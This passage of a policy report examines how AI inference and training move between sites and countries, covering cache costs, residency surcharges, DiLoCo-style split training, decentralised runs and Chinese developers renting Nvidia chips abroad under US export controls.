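As Zhang and colleagues point out, this calculation covers a single turn. After a move, the new site holds the cache, so the extra cost arises once per move and adds up only if a conversation moves repeatedly. At Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.8, 4,096 tokens of history cost about 2 cents as fresh input and 0.2 cents from the cache. An extra cent or two per conversation is enough to cancel a saving on electricity, but it would not stop a company that had a legal reason to move.

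Zhang and colleagues also replayed real conversations in a simulation with sites in Austria, Belgium, Britain and California. One rule ignored the cache, and another charged each possible move for the history that the new site would have to recompute. On one of the two sets of conversations, both rules served about 57% of queries in the cleanest region, but the cache-aware rule recomputed 9.4% of the history instead of 27.7%. Over both sets it emitted 16.1% less carbon on average. A simpler rule picked the cleanest option at the start of a conversation and then stayed there where it could. It also put about 57% of queries in the cleanest region, and recomputed only 2.9% of the history. (Its emissions were higher for another reason, since a conversation that had once needed a large model kept using it.)

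Choosing a country before the first message therefore takes the least computation. Caches also expire, after 30 minutes in the simulation and after five minutes or an hour in the caches Anthropic sells. Someone who returns to a conversation the next morning can continue it in any country without extra computation. The simulation's energy figures come from a formula instead of measurements, and it leaves out network delay, queues and the option of sending the cache itself to the new site.

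### Google's movable work

Since 2021, Google has moved its own work between data centres, including across borders, to use cleaner power. The first version of its system, described in *Our data centers now work harder when the sun shines and wind blows* (2020), changed only when tasks ran. Each day it compared forecasts of the local grid's carbon intensity and the data centre's demand, and moved non-urgent tasks to cleaner hours at the same site. In *We now do more computing where there's cleaner energy* (2021), Google announced that the system could also shift tasks between sites around the world, using day-ahead predictions. Google started with media processing, such as encoding and analysing the files that people upload to YouTube, Photos and Drive. It said that these tasks, like many of its jobs, could technically run in many places, within limits such as privacy laws.

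The best recent figure for scale measures demand response, which means using less power when the grid is short of it. In Terrell (2026), *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, Google's head of advanced energy announced that the company had put 1 gigawatt of demand response into contracts with American utilities, about the capacity of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle. The contracts let Google either limit machine-learning work or shift it, and Wittenberg (2026), in *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster*, reports that the company will not disclose their exact terms. She also cites a Duke University paper in which utilities would cut off flexible customers for an average of 1.7 hours at a time. Many jobs could wait that long, so the figure gives little indication of how much work Google sends elsewhere.

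Tom Wilson of the Electric Power Research Institute told Wittenberg that large operators want these contracts because a flexible data centre can connect to the grid months or years sooner. At the two dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10,000 chips that start work one month sooner produce about $14.6 million of extra computing, while cheaper power would save about $1 million a year on the same chips. An operator that can move work away from a site at short notice can therefore gain far more than the roughly one percent found in the electricity simulations, though the gain depends on where it is trying to build.

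Much of Google's work stays out of these arrangements. Google's *How we're making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* (2025) gives processing a YouTube video as an example of a non-urgent task, and says that Google reduced the power used by machine-learning work in three grid events with a utility in Omaha. It also says that the need for reliability limits flexibility for Search, Maps and cloud customers in essential industries such as health care. Barnard's *Your Flexible Load Still Has a Day Job* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Google told the grid operator for much of the American Midwest that flexibility was a finite resource to use sparingly, mainly in or just before emergencies.

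### Requests that can run anywhere

Companies that sell access to models have a stronger reason than electricity to pool their sites, because demand peaks at different hours in different parts of the world. *SkyWalker* (2025) explains that an operator that handles each region separately needs enough chips for every region's own peak, while one that lets requests cross regions needs only enough for the global peak.

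The major services now offer such pooling. *HACO* (2026), which proposes a way to run AI agents in several places at once, compares the public documentation of leading platforms as of March 2026. The table below lists five of those platforms and adds Anthropic, based on its current *Data residency* documentation.

| Service | Widest option | Narrowest option | What the customer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
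| Azure Foundry (Microsoft) | Any Azure region that has the model | One region | The limits of the chosen option |
| Vertex AI (Google) | Global endpoint | One region | Not the region, if the request used the global endpoint |
| Bedrock (Amazon) | Commercial AWS regions worldwide | One region | The region, from a log |
| Fireworks AI | Worldwide | One region | The limits of the chosen option |
| Workers AI (Cloudflare) | Cloudflare's global network | None described | Region unspecified |
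| Claude API (Anthropic) | Any available geography | United States | A location field in each response |

Most customers' requests may go wherever the default setting allows. Anthropic's default is "global", so requests can run in any country where Anthropic has capacity unless the customer changes the setting. A customer can override the default for a single request or forbid global routing for all its staff. The setting also applies to batch jobs, and each request in a batch can have its own location.

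A customer's data can be stored or processed outside the region where the model runs. Anthropic stores customers' data in the United States, whichever inference option they choose. Its product for large organisations also has a US-only inference setting, but Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* warns that connected services such as Slack process data on their own machines, possibly abroad. OpenAI distinguishes more sharply between *data residency*, which keeps stored content in a region, and *inference residency*, which keeps the model's computation there. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* reported that OpenAI at first extended only data residency to more countries and offered inference residency only in the United States.

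By August 2026 OpenAI offered inference residency in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. According to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*, the UAE option supported only GPT-5.2, not the newer GPT-5.6 models. Work that needs no AI chips, such as checking a user's identity, could still leave the country, so residency did not guarantee that every part of a request stayed there.

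### The price of staying in one country

Anthropic charges 1.1 times its standard price for inference that stays in the United States. For Claude Opus 4.8, that raises the price of a million input tokens from $5.00 to $5.50 and the price of a million output tokens from $25.00 to $27.50. The same multiplier applies when customers use Anthropic's models on Microsoft's cloud and restrict them to its US zone. Amazon adds no surcharge for routing a request across its regions, and for some models it charges less if the request can go anywhere in the world than if it must stay in one geography, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*.

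Anthropic's 10% surcharge is the nearest thing to a market price for fixing where inference happens. A bank that pays it to keep its requests in the United States, whether because of a law, a contract or its own caution, must value that location at a tenth of its bill or more, which is the minimum for R as defined earlier. The surcharge gives no minimum for the many customers who stay on the default.

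It is harder to tell what the restriction costs Anthropic. Cheaper electricity abroad can't explain a gap of 10%, since the largest electricity saving in Luo and Yang's simulation was about 0.6% of the cost of a chip-hour. Pooling demand across regions could explain it. In the three years of demand from the data company Snowflake that *Shaved Ice* examined, the daily peak was on average 34% above the daily low. If the low takes one machine, a site serving one such region alone needs 1.34 machines to do work that averages about 1.17. A worldwide pool with perfectly even demand would need 1.17, or about 13% fewer. Chat traffic may well swing more than database queries, but the United States spans several time zones, which already smooths out part of the swing. This therefore only shows that pooling could be worth something like 10%.

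The surcharge may also have little to do with cost. Customers who must keep data in the country have fewer sellers to choose from, so sellers can charge them more. But some of it may cover real costs, since chips may be scarcer in the United States than elsewhere, and running separate pools takes staff and auditing. The surcharge therefore doesn't show what fixing the location costs Anthropic. That cost is at most 10% of the standard price only if the company earns at least as much per token on restricted requests as on standard ones.

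Outside the United States, customers who want inference kept in their own country may have to accept a lower-quality model, or may find no such service. Anthropic's own service offers only "global" and "US" inference, so a French customer that wants inference to stay in France has to go to a cloud company that resells the models, if one offers that region. OpenAI's customers in the Emirates get in-country inference, but with an older model. If a government required all inference for its citizens to run at home, the requirement would cost little to meet in a country with many AI data centres, but in some others it could leave people without the newest models.

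### Capacity that customers have already paid for

*Shaved Ice* lists discounts of 27 to 37% for cloud customers who commit to buying capacity for one year, and 50 to 55% for those who commit for three, on eight types of general-purpose machine from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Capacity without a commitment cost on average 2.1 times as much as capacity on a three-year plan. Customers normally can't reduce a commitment once they make it.

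A customer that has committed to a machine in Germany for three years, at a price of 1 per hour, still owes that 1 if it runs its work in Britain instead. Renting in Britain without a commitment adds 2.1, so each hour costs 3.1. No saving on electricity comes close to that difference, and a legal burden would have to be very heavy to justify it. Even if the customer got the three-year price in Britain, it would pay for both machines until the German commitment ended.

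These prices are for ordinary cloud machines. *Shaved Ice* does not cover AI chips, which have their own contracts. But the picture is similar for Amazon's AI service. Amazon recommends keeping requests in one region if a customer has provisioned throughput, which is capacity reserved for a particular model.

A commitment to reserve machines in a named region ties work to that region, but a customer that has only promised to spend a certain amount with a cloud company can still move work between that company's regions. Snowflake's demand for one type of machine grew 3.9-fold over the three years. A customer that grew at that pace after committing to enough machines for all its needs on the first day would have only about a quarter of its demand under that commitment three years later, and could put the rest anywhere. A new rule would therefore cause few existing workloads to move in its first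 year or two, but could still determine where new ones go.

### Which requests already cross borders

Inference is normally most likely to cross a border when customers send single questions, first messages or overnight batches through global endpoints. These requests have no cache tying them to one site, global endpoints come with no guarantee of processing in any particular country, and operators profit from using idle chips elsewhere. Background agents can change sites almost as easily between tasks, but their long histories tie them to one site while a task is running.

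The documentation describes what operators may do but doesn't give the number of requests that actually cross borders. An operator has little reason to send an ordinary question abroad when the nearest site has free chips. Most crossings probably happen when a region is busiest, or when a site loses power or capacity, as the Virginia site did in the test by Williams and colleagues.

Requests stay in one country mainly because a customer has asked for this and the provider sells it as an option. These customers include hospitals, banks and public bodies under data-residency laws, and companies that have reserved capacity in a region. Long conversations tend to stay at the site where they started until their cache expires. Distance alone keeps only a few services in place, such as voice assistants and code completion.

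The first difficulty in applying a rule that depends on where inference runs is finding out where it ran. A company that uses Google's global endpoint cannot tell from the service in which country its request ran, and neither can the person who reads the answer. Amazon's and Anthropic's customers can look up the location afterward. The provider that routed the request is always in the best position to know, so an official who wanted to check would have to ask it.

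## Moving or splitting a training run: transfer costs and multi-site experiments

A developer that wants to train a model in another country can move the whole run there or split it between countries. To move a run, the developer mainly needs to find machines there. Splitting a run also requires reducing the data that its chips exchange at every step, which researchers have found ways to do.

### Moving a whole run

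DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At four bytes each, the tokens take up about 60 terabytes. A checkpoint has to store every parameter and, typically, two running averages that the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) keeps for each one. At four bytes per number, that comes to about 8 terabytes, so 10 is a generous allowance. If a transfer can use the whole link, it takes this long:

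| Link speed | Text and checkpoint (70 TB) | Checkpoint alone (10 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 1.6 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 16 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 6.5 days | 22 hours |

Sending the 70 terabytes would cost $5,600 at an illustrative egress charge of eight cents a gigabyte. Pretraining Reflection's Beam, a model of similar size, took about 3.2 million chip-hours, or about $6.5 million at the two dollars an hour assumed earlier. The egress charge is therefore less than 0.1 percent of the cost of the run.

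Idle chips could cost much more. If 6,144 of them waited 6.5 days for the slow link to deliver everything, they would cost about $1.9 million. But the developer can copy the text while the run continues at the old site, or send it as the new site needs it. Sending 60 terabytes over a 22-day run takes only about 250 megabits a second. The run then has to wait only for the last checkpoint, and the idle chips cost about $270,000 on the slow link and less than $3,000 on the fast one.

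A second cluster is much harder to get than a fast link, because it needs enough free chips of a suitable type and a fast enough network between them. *GeoPipe* (2025), which presents a framework for training across several data centres, notes that companies leasing out chips often have them scattered across regions. Its developers tested the framework on 64 Huawei chips at three sites.

The number of chips a training run needs depends on how long the developer will wait. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open model with 535 billion parameters that began training in August 2026 and needs about three months. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that the run uses 792 chips in 11 Nvidia racks and about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Beam, which took slightly more computing, finished pretraining in three weeks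 with nearly eight times as many chips. A developer that can wait three months could therefore move a run of this size to many more clusters. Marin's chips would draw about one megawatt at 1.3 kilowatts each.

Software also ties a run to the machines its engineers know. An earlier Marin model trained on Google's TPU chips. For the new one, the team had to write its own code to spread the model over Nvidia chips, because its usual software had no mature way to do this. Simpson (2026) writes in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* that people had considered it unfeasible to pretrain a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public machines, partly because of the network between the chips. Flexible software solved that problem, so a cluster that looks unsuitable may need only some months of engineering.

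Using chips from two makers in one run takes further work. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, first passed data between the two kinds of chip through CPUs, then developed a more direct route to improve performance.

The transfer costs also leave out the risk that someone steals the weights. Anyone who controls the machines at the new site could copy the model, so a developer that moves a run abroad has to trust the site's owner, its staff and the local government. For a company whose weights are worth billions, this risk is probably a stronger reason to stay than anything in the table. It matters little to Marin's developers, who publish their weights.

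### Why chips in a training run communicate constantly

At each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and compute a *gradient*, which gives the direction and amount to change each parameter to improve the model's predictions. In *data parallelism*, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process a different part of the batch. They average their gradients before changing any parameter so that the copies stay identical.

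A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers also have to divide each copy. They can place different layers on different chips (*pipeline parallelism*) or divide the calculations inside a layer (*tensor parallelism*). The chips then exchange intermediate results many times within a single step. Reflection kept the heaviest of this traffic inside Beam's racks. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) put internet connections at hundreds of megabits a second, about a thousand times slower than the links between machines in a data centre.

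Epoch AI estimated that training DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism over home connections would take about 5,000 years. Each of the run's roughly 235,000 steps would require sending and receiving 671 billion 32-bit numbers, which takes about eight days at 60 megabits a second.

To split a run between distant sites, a developer therefore has to install much faster links or find a way to exchange less data. Large companies have installed faster links, while most of the research is on exchanging less data.

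### Private cables between company sites

NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, with roughly 1,500 chips in each, and reached over 96% of the throughput of 3,072 chips in one building. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a direct connection between two of the company's largest AI sites, to be used for training new models. The sites are about 700 miles and five states apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, according to the engineering notes in *multicluster training*. Google split its Gemini 2.5 run among nearby buildings.

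Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates how far this could go. It imagines a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times larger than the largest at the time, drawing 10 gigawatts at 23 sites in the eastern United States. A ring of 4,800 kilometres of fibre joins them. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The largest useful batch would be about 1.1 billion tokens, so training on 2,000 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 million steps.
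2. To finish in 100 days, each step can take at most 4.8 seconds. If synchronisation may add no more than 5%, the sites have about 0.25 seconds to exchange gradients.
3. Light in fibre covers 4,800 kilometres in 24 milliseconds, so distance uses up only a tenth of that time.
4. Sending the gradients of a model with 72 trillion parameters in the remaining time takes a link of about 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites.

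Such a network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI concludes that a company could split a run this way, but expects companies to prefer single large campuses until they can't get enough power in one place. A split run has more links that can fail and needs permits in more places. It also can't use any future training method that needs more communication than the cables can carry.

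This calculation does not apply to sites on different continents. According to Epoch AI, MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, carries 200 terabits per second. A 6-petabit-per-second link would therefore need about 30 such cables. Private cables can join sites in several states, or perhaps in neighbouring countries, but a run on two continents would have to exchange much less data.

### DiLoCo: training apart and averaging the changes

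Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed the method that most later work builds on. The name stands for distributed low-communication training. Each site starts with the same parameters, θ, and trains alone on its own text for H steps. Site *m* ends up with its own version, θₘ. The sites then send each other their changes, and every site applies the same update:

Δ = average over all sites of (θ − θₘ)

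new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

OuterOpt is an *outer optimiser*, which treats the averaged change, Δ, as if it were a gradient. If it only subtracted Δ from θ, the new parameters would be the average of the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so the parameters move further when successive rounds change them in the same direction.

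The sites communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H. With eight sites, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training on a standard web-text dataset while communicating 500 times less.

In a 22-day training run the size of DeepSeek-V3, each step lasts about eight seconds. With ordinary data parallelism at 32 bits per number, a site would have to send about 2.7 terabits a second. If the sites exchanged their changes to the model every 100 steps and rounded each number to 8 bits, the rate would fall by a factor of 400, to about 6.7 gigabits a second. That is a tiny fraction of one transatlantic cable's capacity, and many data centres could already manage it.

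In the original method, the sites send all of this at once and wait for it to arrive. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them in turn while the chips go on computing, but every site still has to train at the pace of the slowest. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, each site trains at its own speed and sends fragments to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived without waiting for late sites.

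Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters this way across four American regions. The links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and training ran more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for data parallelism.

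The method also lets a run use spare chips as they become available. In one experiment, Google trained on at least four sites throughout and at times on as many as 16, imitating capacity that becomes free at night. The run used the same total computing and finished in 62% of the usual time, with no loss of model quality. Ordinary training with the same extra chips took 80% of the usual time. In another test, sites with two different generations of Google chip produced a model about as good as one from fully synchronised training.

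It is less clear how much computing DiLoCo wastes. Epoch AI bases one estimate on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), which studies how the method behaves as models grow. Going from one site to eight hurt the model as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the inefficiency keeps growing at that rate, 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a single cluster, while a company with two sites would need only about 14% more.

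Google's newer tests found almost no loss of performance. Models whose training was split among eight groups averaged 64.1% across benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, which could reconcile the two results. But its largest comparison used a model with nine billion parameters, while Beam and DeepSeek-V3 have more than 500 billion. Nobody outside the largest companies can easily check whether the trend holds at that size.

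### Runs over the internet

Several start-ups want to train models on chips that belong to many unrelated owners. The table below lists four of their runs. The FLOP figures use the same rule of six operations per parameter per token that Reflection used.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved machines |
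| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | Anyone, with up to 20 counted per round |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | Anyone, 330 machines in all |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo, with 100 steps between synchronisations. The machines trained for about 38 minutes between synchronisations, which took about eight minutes each, so they were computing 82% of the time.

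Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what was in March 2026 the largest pretraining run of this kind. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and trained alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes. It then sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each, with 12 more bits to say which parameter each change belonged to. A full exchange would send 4,096 numbers of 32 bits, so the compression is

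(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) = 146 times

Participants recorded everything they had not sent and added it to the next round. Synchronising took about 70 seconds, so the machines were computing 94.5% of the time.

Lidin and colleagues assume links of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Their compression figures imply that each participant's update is about two gigabytes. Downloading the updates of 19 others at 500 megabits a second would take about ten minutes, not 70 seconds. The figures seem to fit only if each of a participant's eight chips had its own such link, for a total of several gigabits a second. Covenant-72B is therefore better evidence that small data centres can pool their chips than that households can.

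The model did about as well on standard tests as centrally trained models of similar size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two runs used different data, so this comparison can't show how much the training method lowers quality.

The Pluralis-8B run comes closer to training by volunteers at home. Avraham and colleagues ran it for 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. They divided the model's layers into seven stages and gave each machine one stage, which let people with small cards take part. They compressed the traffic between stages about a hundredfold. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional cluster would have. It continued while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

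Prime Intellect has also spread reinforcement learning over the internet. Its INTELLECT-2 run trained a model with 32 billion parameters, using more than 800 machines to generate attempts at problems. Inference used four times as much compute as training, much as in Beam's case. The company ran the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster.

### The gap to the frontier

Covenant-72B used about a seventh as much compute as Beam and about a thousandth as much as the largest run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. If each participant brought the minimum of eight chips, at most about 160 were contributing at once. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site alone holds the equivalent of 769,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

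In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to happen within the decade because of limited chip supply. It does not consider bandwidth a barrier, because developers could combine compression methods that they have so far mostly used separately. Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* also argues that no basic technical obstacle remains, though the company builds such systems and has an interest in saying so.

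Epoch AI estimates how many chips such a project could attract from two earlier ones. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak while simulating proteins, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The machines that secure Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The second estimate is 150 times the first, mostly because Bitcoin pays its participants and Folding@home did not. Covenant-72B also rewarded participants through a blockchain, so the size of future runs may depend on whether anyone can make contributing profitable.

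The decentralized training runs of 2026 have not kept up the earlier pace of growth in compute. Epoch AI estimated that the largest earlier runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B falls within that range, and Pluralis-8B, published in July, falls below it. Twentyfold growth would take the record for decentralized runs past 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Two runs are too few to establish a slowdown, but frontier runs still used about a thousand times more compute than the largest decentralized ones.

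### Failures and dishonest participants

One drawback of splitting a run between sites, according to Epoch AI, is that it adds points of failure. Failures are already common inside a single cluster. Meta's Llama 3 405B run, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

Google argues that splitting a run across sites makes it more reliable, as long as no site waits for the others, because a chip failure then delays only its own site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. With the chips in eight independent groups, the run spent 88% of its chip time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could drop failed parts. Google's announcement gives 27% for conventional training, but that figure is for a run that can't drop failed parts, so 58%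 is the fairer comparison. Google's actual experiments used only a few thousand chips.

Strangers who contribute chips may send useless or harmful updates, or copy someone else's work to collect a reward. In the Covenant-72B run, a checking program measured how much each update improved the model's predictions, both on the text assigned to that participant and on other text. A participant whose update helped more on the other text had probably not done the assigned work, so it received a negative score. The system also scaled every update to a typical size so that no participant could dominate the average.

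Such checks use up some of the gains. On average, participants submitted 24.4 updates in each round, but only 16.9 counted. If all the updates represented equal amounts of work, about 30% of the work was wasted, and the share of computing time that improved the model was about 65%, rather than 94.5%. A company that splits a run among its own sites avoids this waste.

The two main designs differ in how they expose the model to theft. With DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model, so each additional site is another place where someone could steal it. In Pluralis-8B, no participant held more than one stage of the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) extends this idea to keep participants from ever collecting the full weights. That would protect the model's owner, but no single participant could then give an inspector a complete copy.

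### Runs that cross a border

The split runs that Microsoft and Google have described stayed within the United States, at sites each company controlled. Distance alone would not stop them from including a site abroad. Crossing an ocean adds tens of milliseconds to each exchange between sites, but with DiLoCo these exchanges happen no more than once every few seconds and run in the background.

Small training runs have already been split across borders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites models of up to 10 billion parameters that start-ups had trained across continents. *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that maintains open software for running data centres, describes a test environment with Nvidia chips in Quebec, AMD chips in Atlanta and the controlling machines in Frankfurt. Three countries' laws could apply to a single job there, and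 the Frankfurt site that controls it has no AI chips.

A company has less legal reason to split a run across a border than to move it. Moving the whole run ends the old host country's territorial claim over the computing, while splitting it leaves each country with a claim over the part on its soil. Splitting mainly helps against rules that count computing per site or per provider, and legal texts differ on whether they do. For now the stronger reasons to split are practical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that five gigawatts is hard to find in one place and easier to find across several counties or states.

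A company that splits a large run in this way does little to hide it. Each of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's example would draw at least 300 megawatts, and Epoch AI can reliably find data centres above 100 megawatts. The companies involved are also few and well known.

Training runs over the internet are harder to detect, so Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) treat them as a separate problem in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They warn that a peer-to-peer run would have no off switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats this warning and adds that regulators could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if the method keeps scaling.

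The two open runs of 2026 had more central points than that warning suggests. In Pluralis-8B, a single program run by the organisers admitted every new machine, and the organisers' own servers saved the checkpoints. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged all their updates through storage at Cloudflare, an American company. A regulator could have approached the Pluralis-8B organisers or Cloudflare. Later developers could remove these central points, but the Pluralis-8B organisers used theirs to keep out malicious software and to stop new machines from joining faster than the run could absorb them, so removing them would have drawbacks.

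Epoch AI concludes that such projects set a lower limit on the size of model a government can regulate if it relies on training happening in large data centres. Based on the 2026 runs, that limit is around 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Training above the limit still takes at least thousands of advanced chips, wherever they are, which is why Kryś, Sharma and Egan argue that export controls on chips remain relevant even if training no longer needs a single site.

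## Cases in which computing moved because of a rule

Cheaper electricity gives companies little reason to move AI work abroad, but Chinese developers have had a much stronger reason since October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Most public information about their response comes from news reports that cite unnamed sources. Bitcoin mining is a useful comparison because China banned it in 2021 and researchers tracked where the machines ran afterward.

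### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count the AI chips that Chinese companies can use, describes how the United States tightened its restrictions in steps. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by making two chips with slower networking for the Chinese market. The United States barred those in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20, which it sold in China until April 2025.

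Quartz (2026) reports that since November 2023, companies headquartered in China and their foreign subsidiaries have needed a US licence to acquire the restricted chips anywhere outside the United States. Renting the chips required no such licence until the remote-access rule of November 2026. A Chinese developer could therefore send its jobs abroad without moving its headquarters, by leasing machines in Malaysia from a non-Chinese owner.

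Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao models, were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia, according to two people with direct knowledge. They were cited in *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The same people described a steady increase in offshore training after Washington moved to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. Neither company commented.

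TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes a plan for ByteDance to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud provider that Nvidia had approved as a partner. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) mentions Tencent's $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200 chips. It also mentions that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 chips of the same generation, Blackwell, in Indonesia.

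| Developer | Where | Capacity reported | Work reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Southeast Asia | No figure | Training Qwen |
| ByteDance | Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia | About 36,000 chips in one deal | Training Doubao |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 chips | Not specified |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 chips | Training for finance and science |
| Moonshot AI | Thailand, according to a White House official | No figure | Disputed |

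Moonshot's case is the least settled. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, a senior White House official accused it of obtaining restricted chips illegally and of using others remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. But *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites Chinese financing documents in which Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China. Moonshot disputes the documents. It may have trained K3 in Thailand, China, or both.

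Tan doubts that individual renters have enough chips to matter, citing INF Tech as an example. Its 2,300 chips would need about 16 years for a run as large as the biggest that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. But the 535-billion-parameter Marin model needs 792 chips for about three months, so INF Tech could train a similar model in about one month if its chips are comparable. ByteDance's 36,000 chips would take two days with perfect scaling, and longer in practice.

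Tencent's contract, at $80,000 per chip, also gives a rough idea of what it costs to go abroad. The price comes to $1.83 an hour over five years, the low end of the five to seven that Tan gives for Chinese reservations in Southeast Asia, or about $3 an hour over three years. Neither is far from the $2 assumed earlier for an ordinary chip-hour, so Tencent doesn't seem to have paid a large premium for computing outside China.

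### Why training left and much inference stayed

In China, training moved more visibly than inference, although the simulations of electricity-driven shifting treat inference as easier to move. The Financial Times' sources said that Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips for training but were turning to locally made chips for inference. Chinese law also bars the large technology companies from sending private data abroad, which would cover many user requests. The same law requires training to stay in China when it uses a Chinese client's own data to customise a model.

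Alibaba and ByteDance run inference in Southeast Asian data centres for customers outside China, and they would probably need sites there even without US chip restrictions. This is one of several reasons not to attribute all of the growth to export controls. Another, according to Asia Times, is that Beijing wants data centres in China to favour domestic processors such as Huawei's, so Chinese policy may also force companies that prefer Nvidia to look abroad.

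The best evidence that the US restrictions mattered is that offshore training rose after the H20 curbs. But at almost the same time, in May 2025, the Trump administration said it would scrap a planned rule that would have capped chip sales to countries such as Malaysia. Developers therefore had more reason to rent chips there just as data-centre owners became freer to buy them.

The restrictions also don't explain why the work went to Malaysia in particular. Tan points out that Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips inside the United States. He thinks they probably preferred other countries because the US government has more power to collect intelligence at home. If he is right, export controls gave the companies a reason to move work out of China, and fear of surveillance influenced where they moved it.

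### How much capacity they use

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, where one unit is the peak arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Adding its figures for chips in China gives this total:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
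| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 16% |

The figure in the top row is the least certain. ChinaTalk assigned a range of possible sizes to each overseas cluster it knew of, added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and multiplied by a factor to account for undiscovered clusters. It then drew values at random many times and took the median, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

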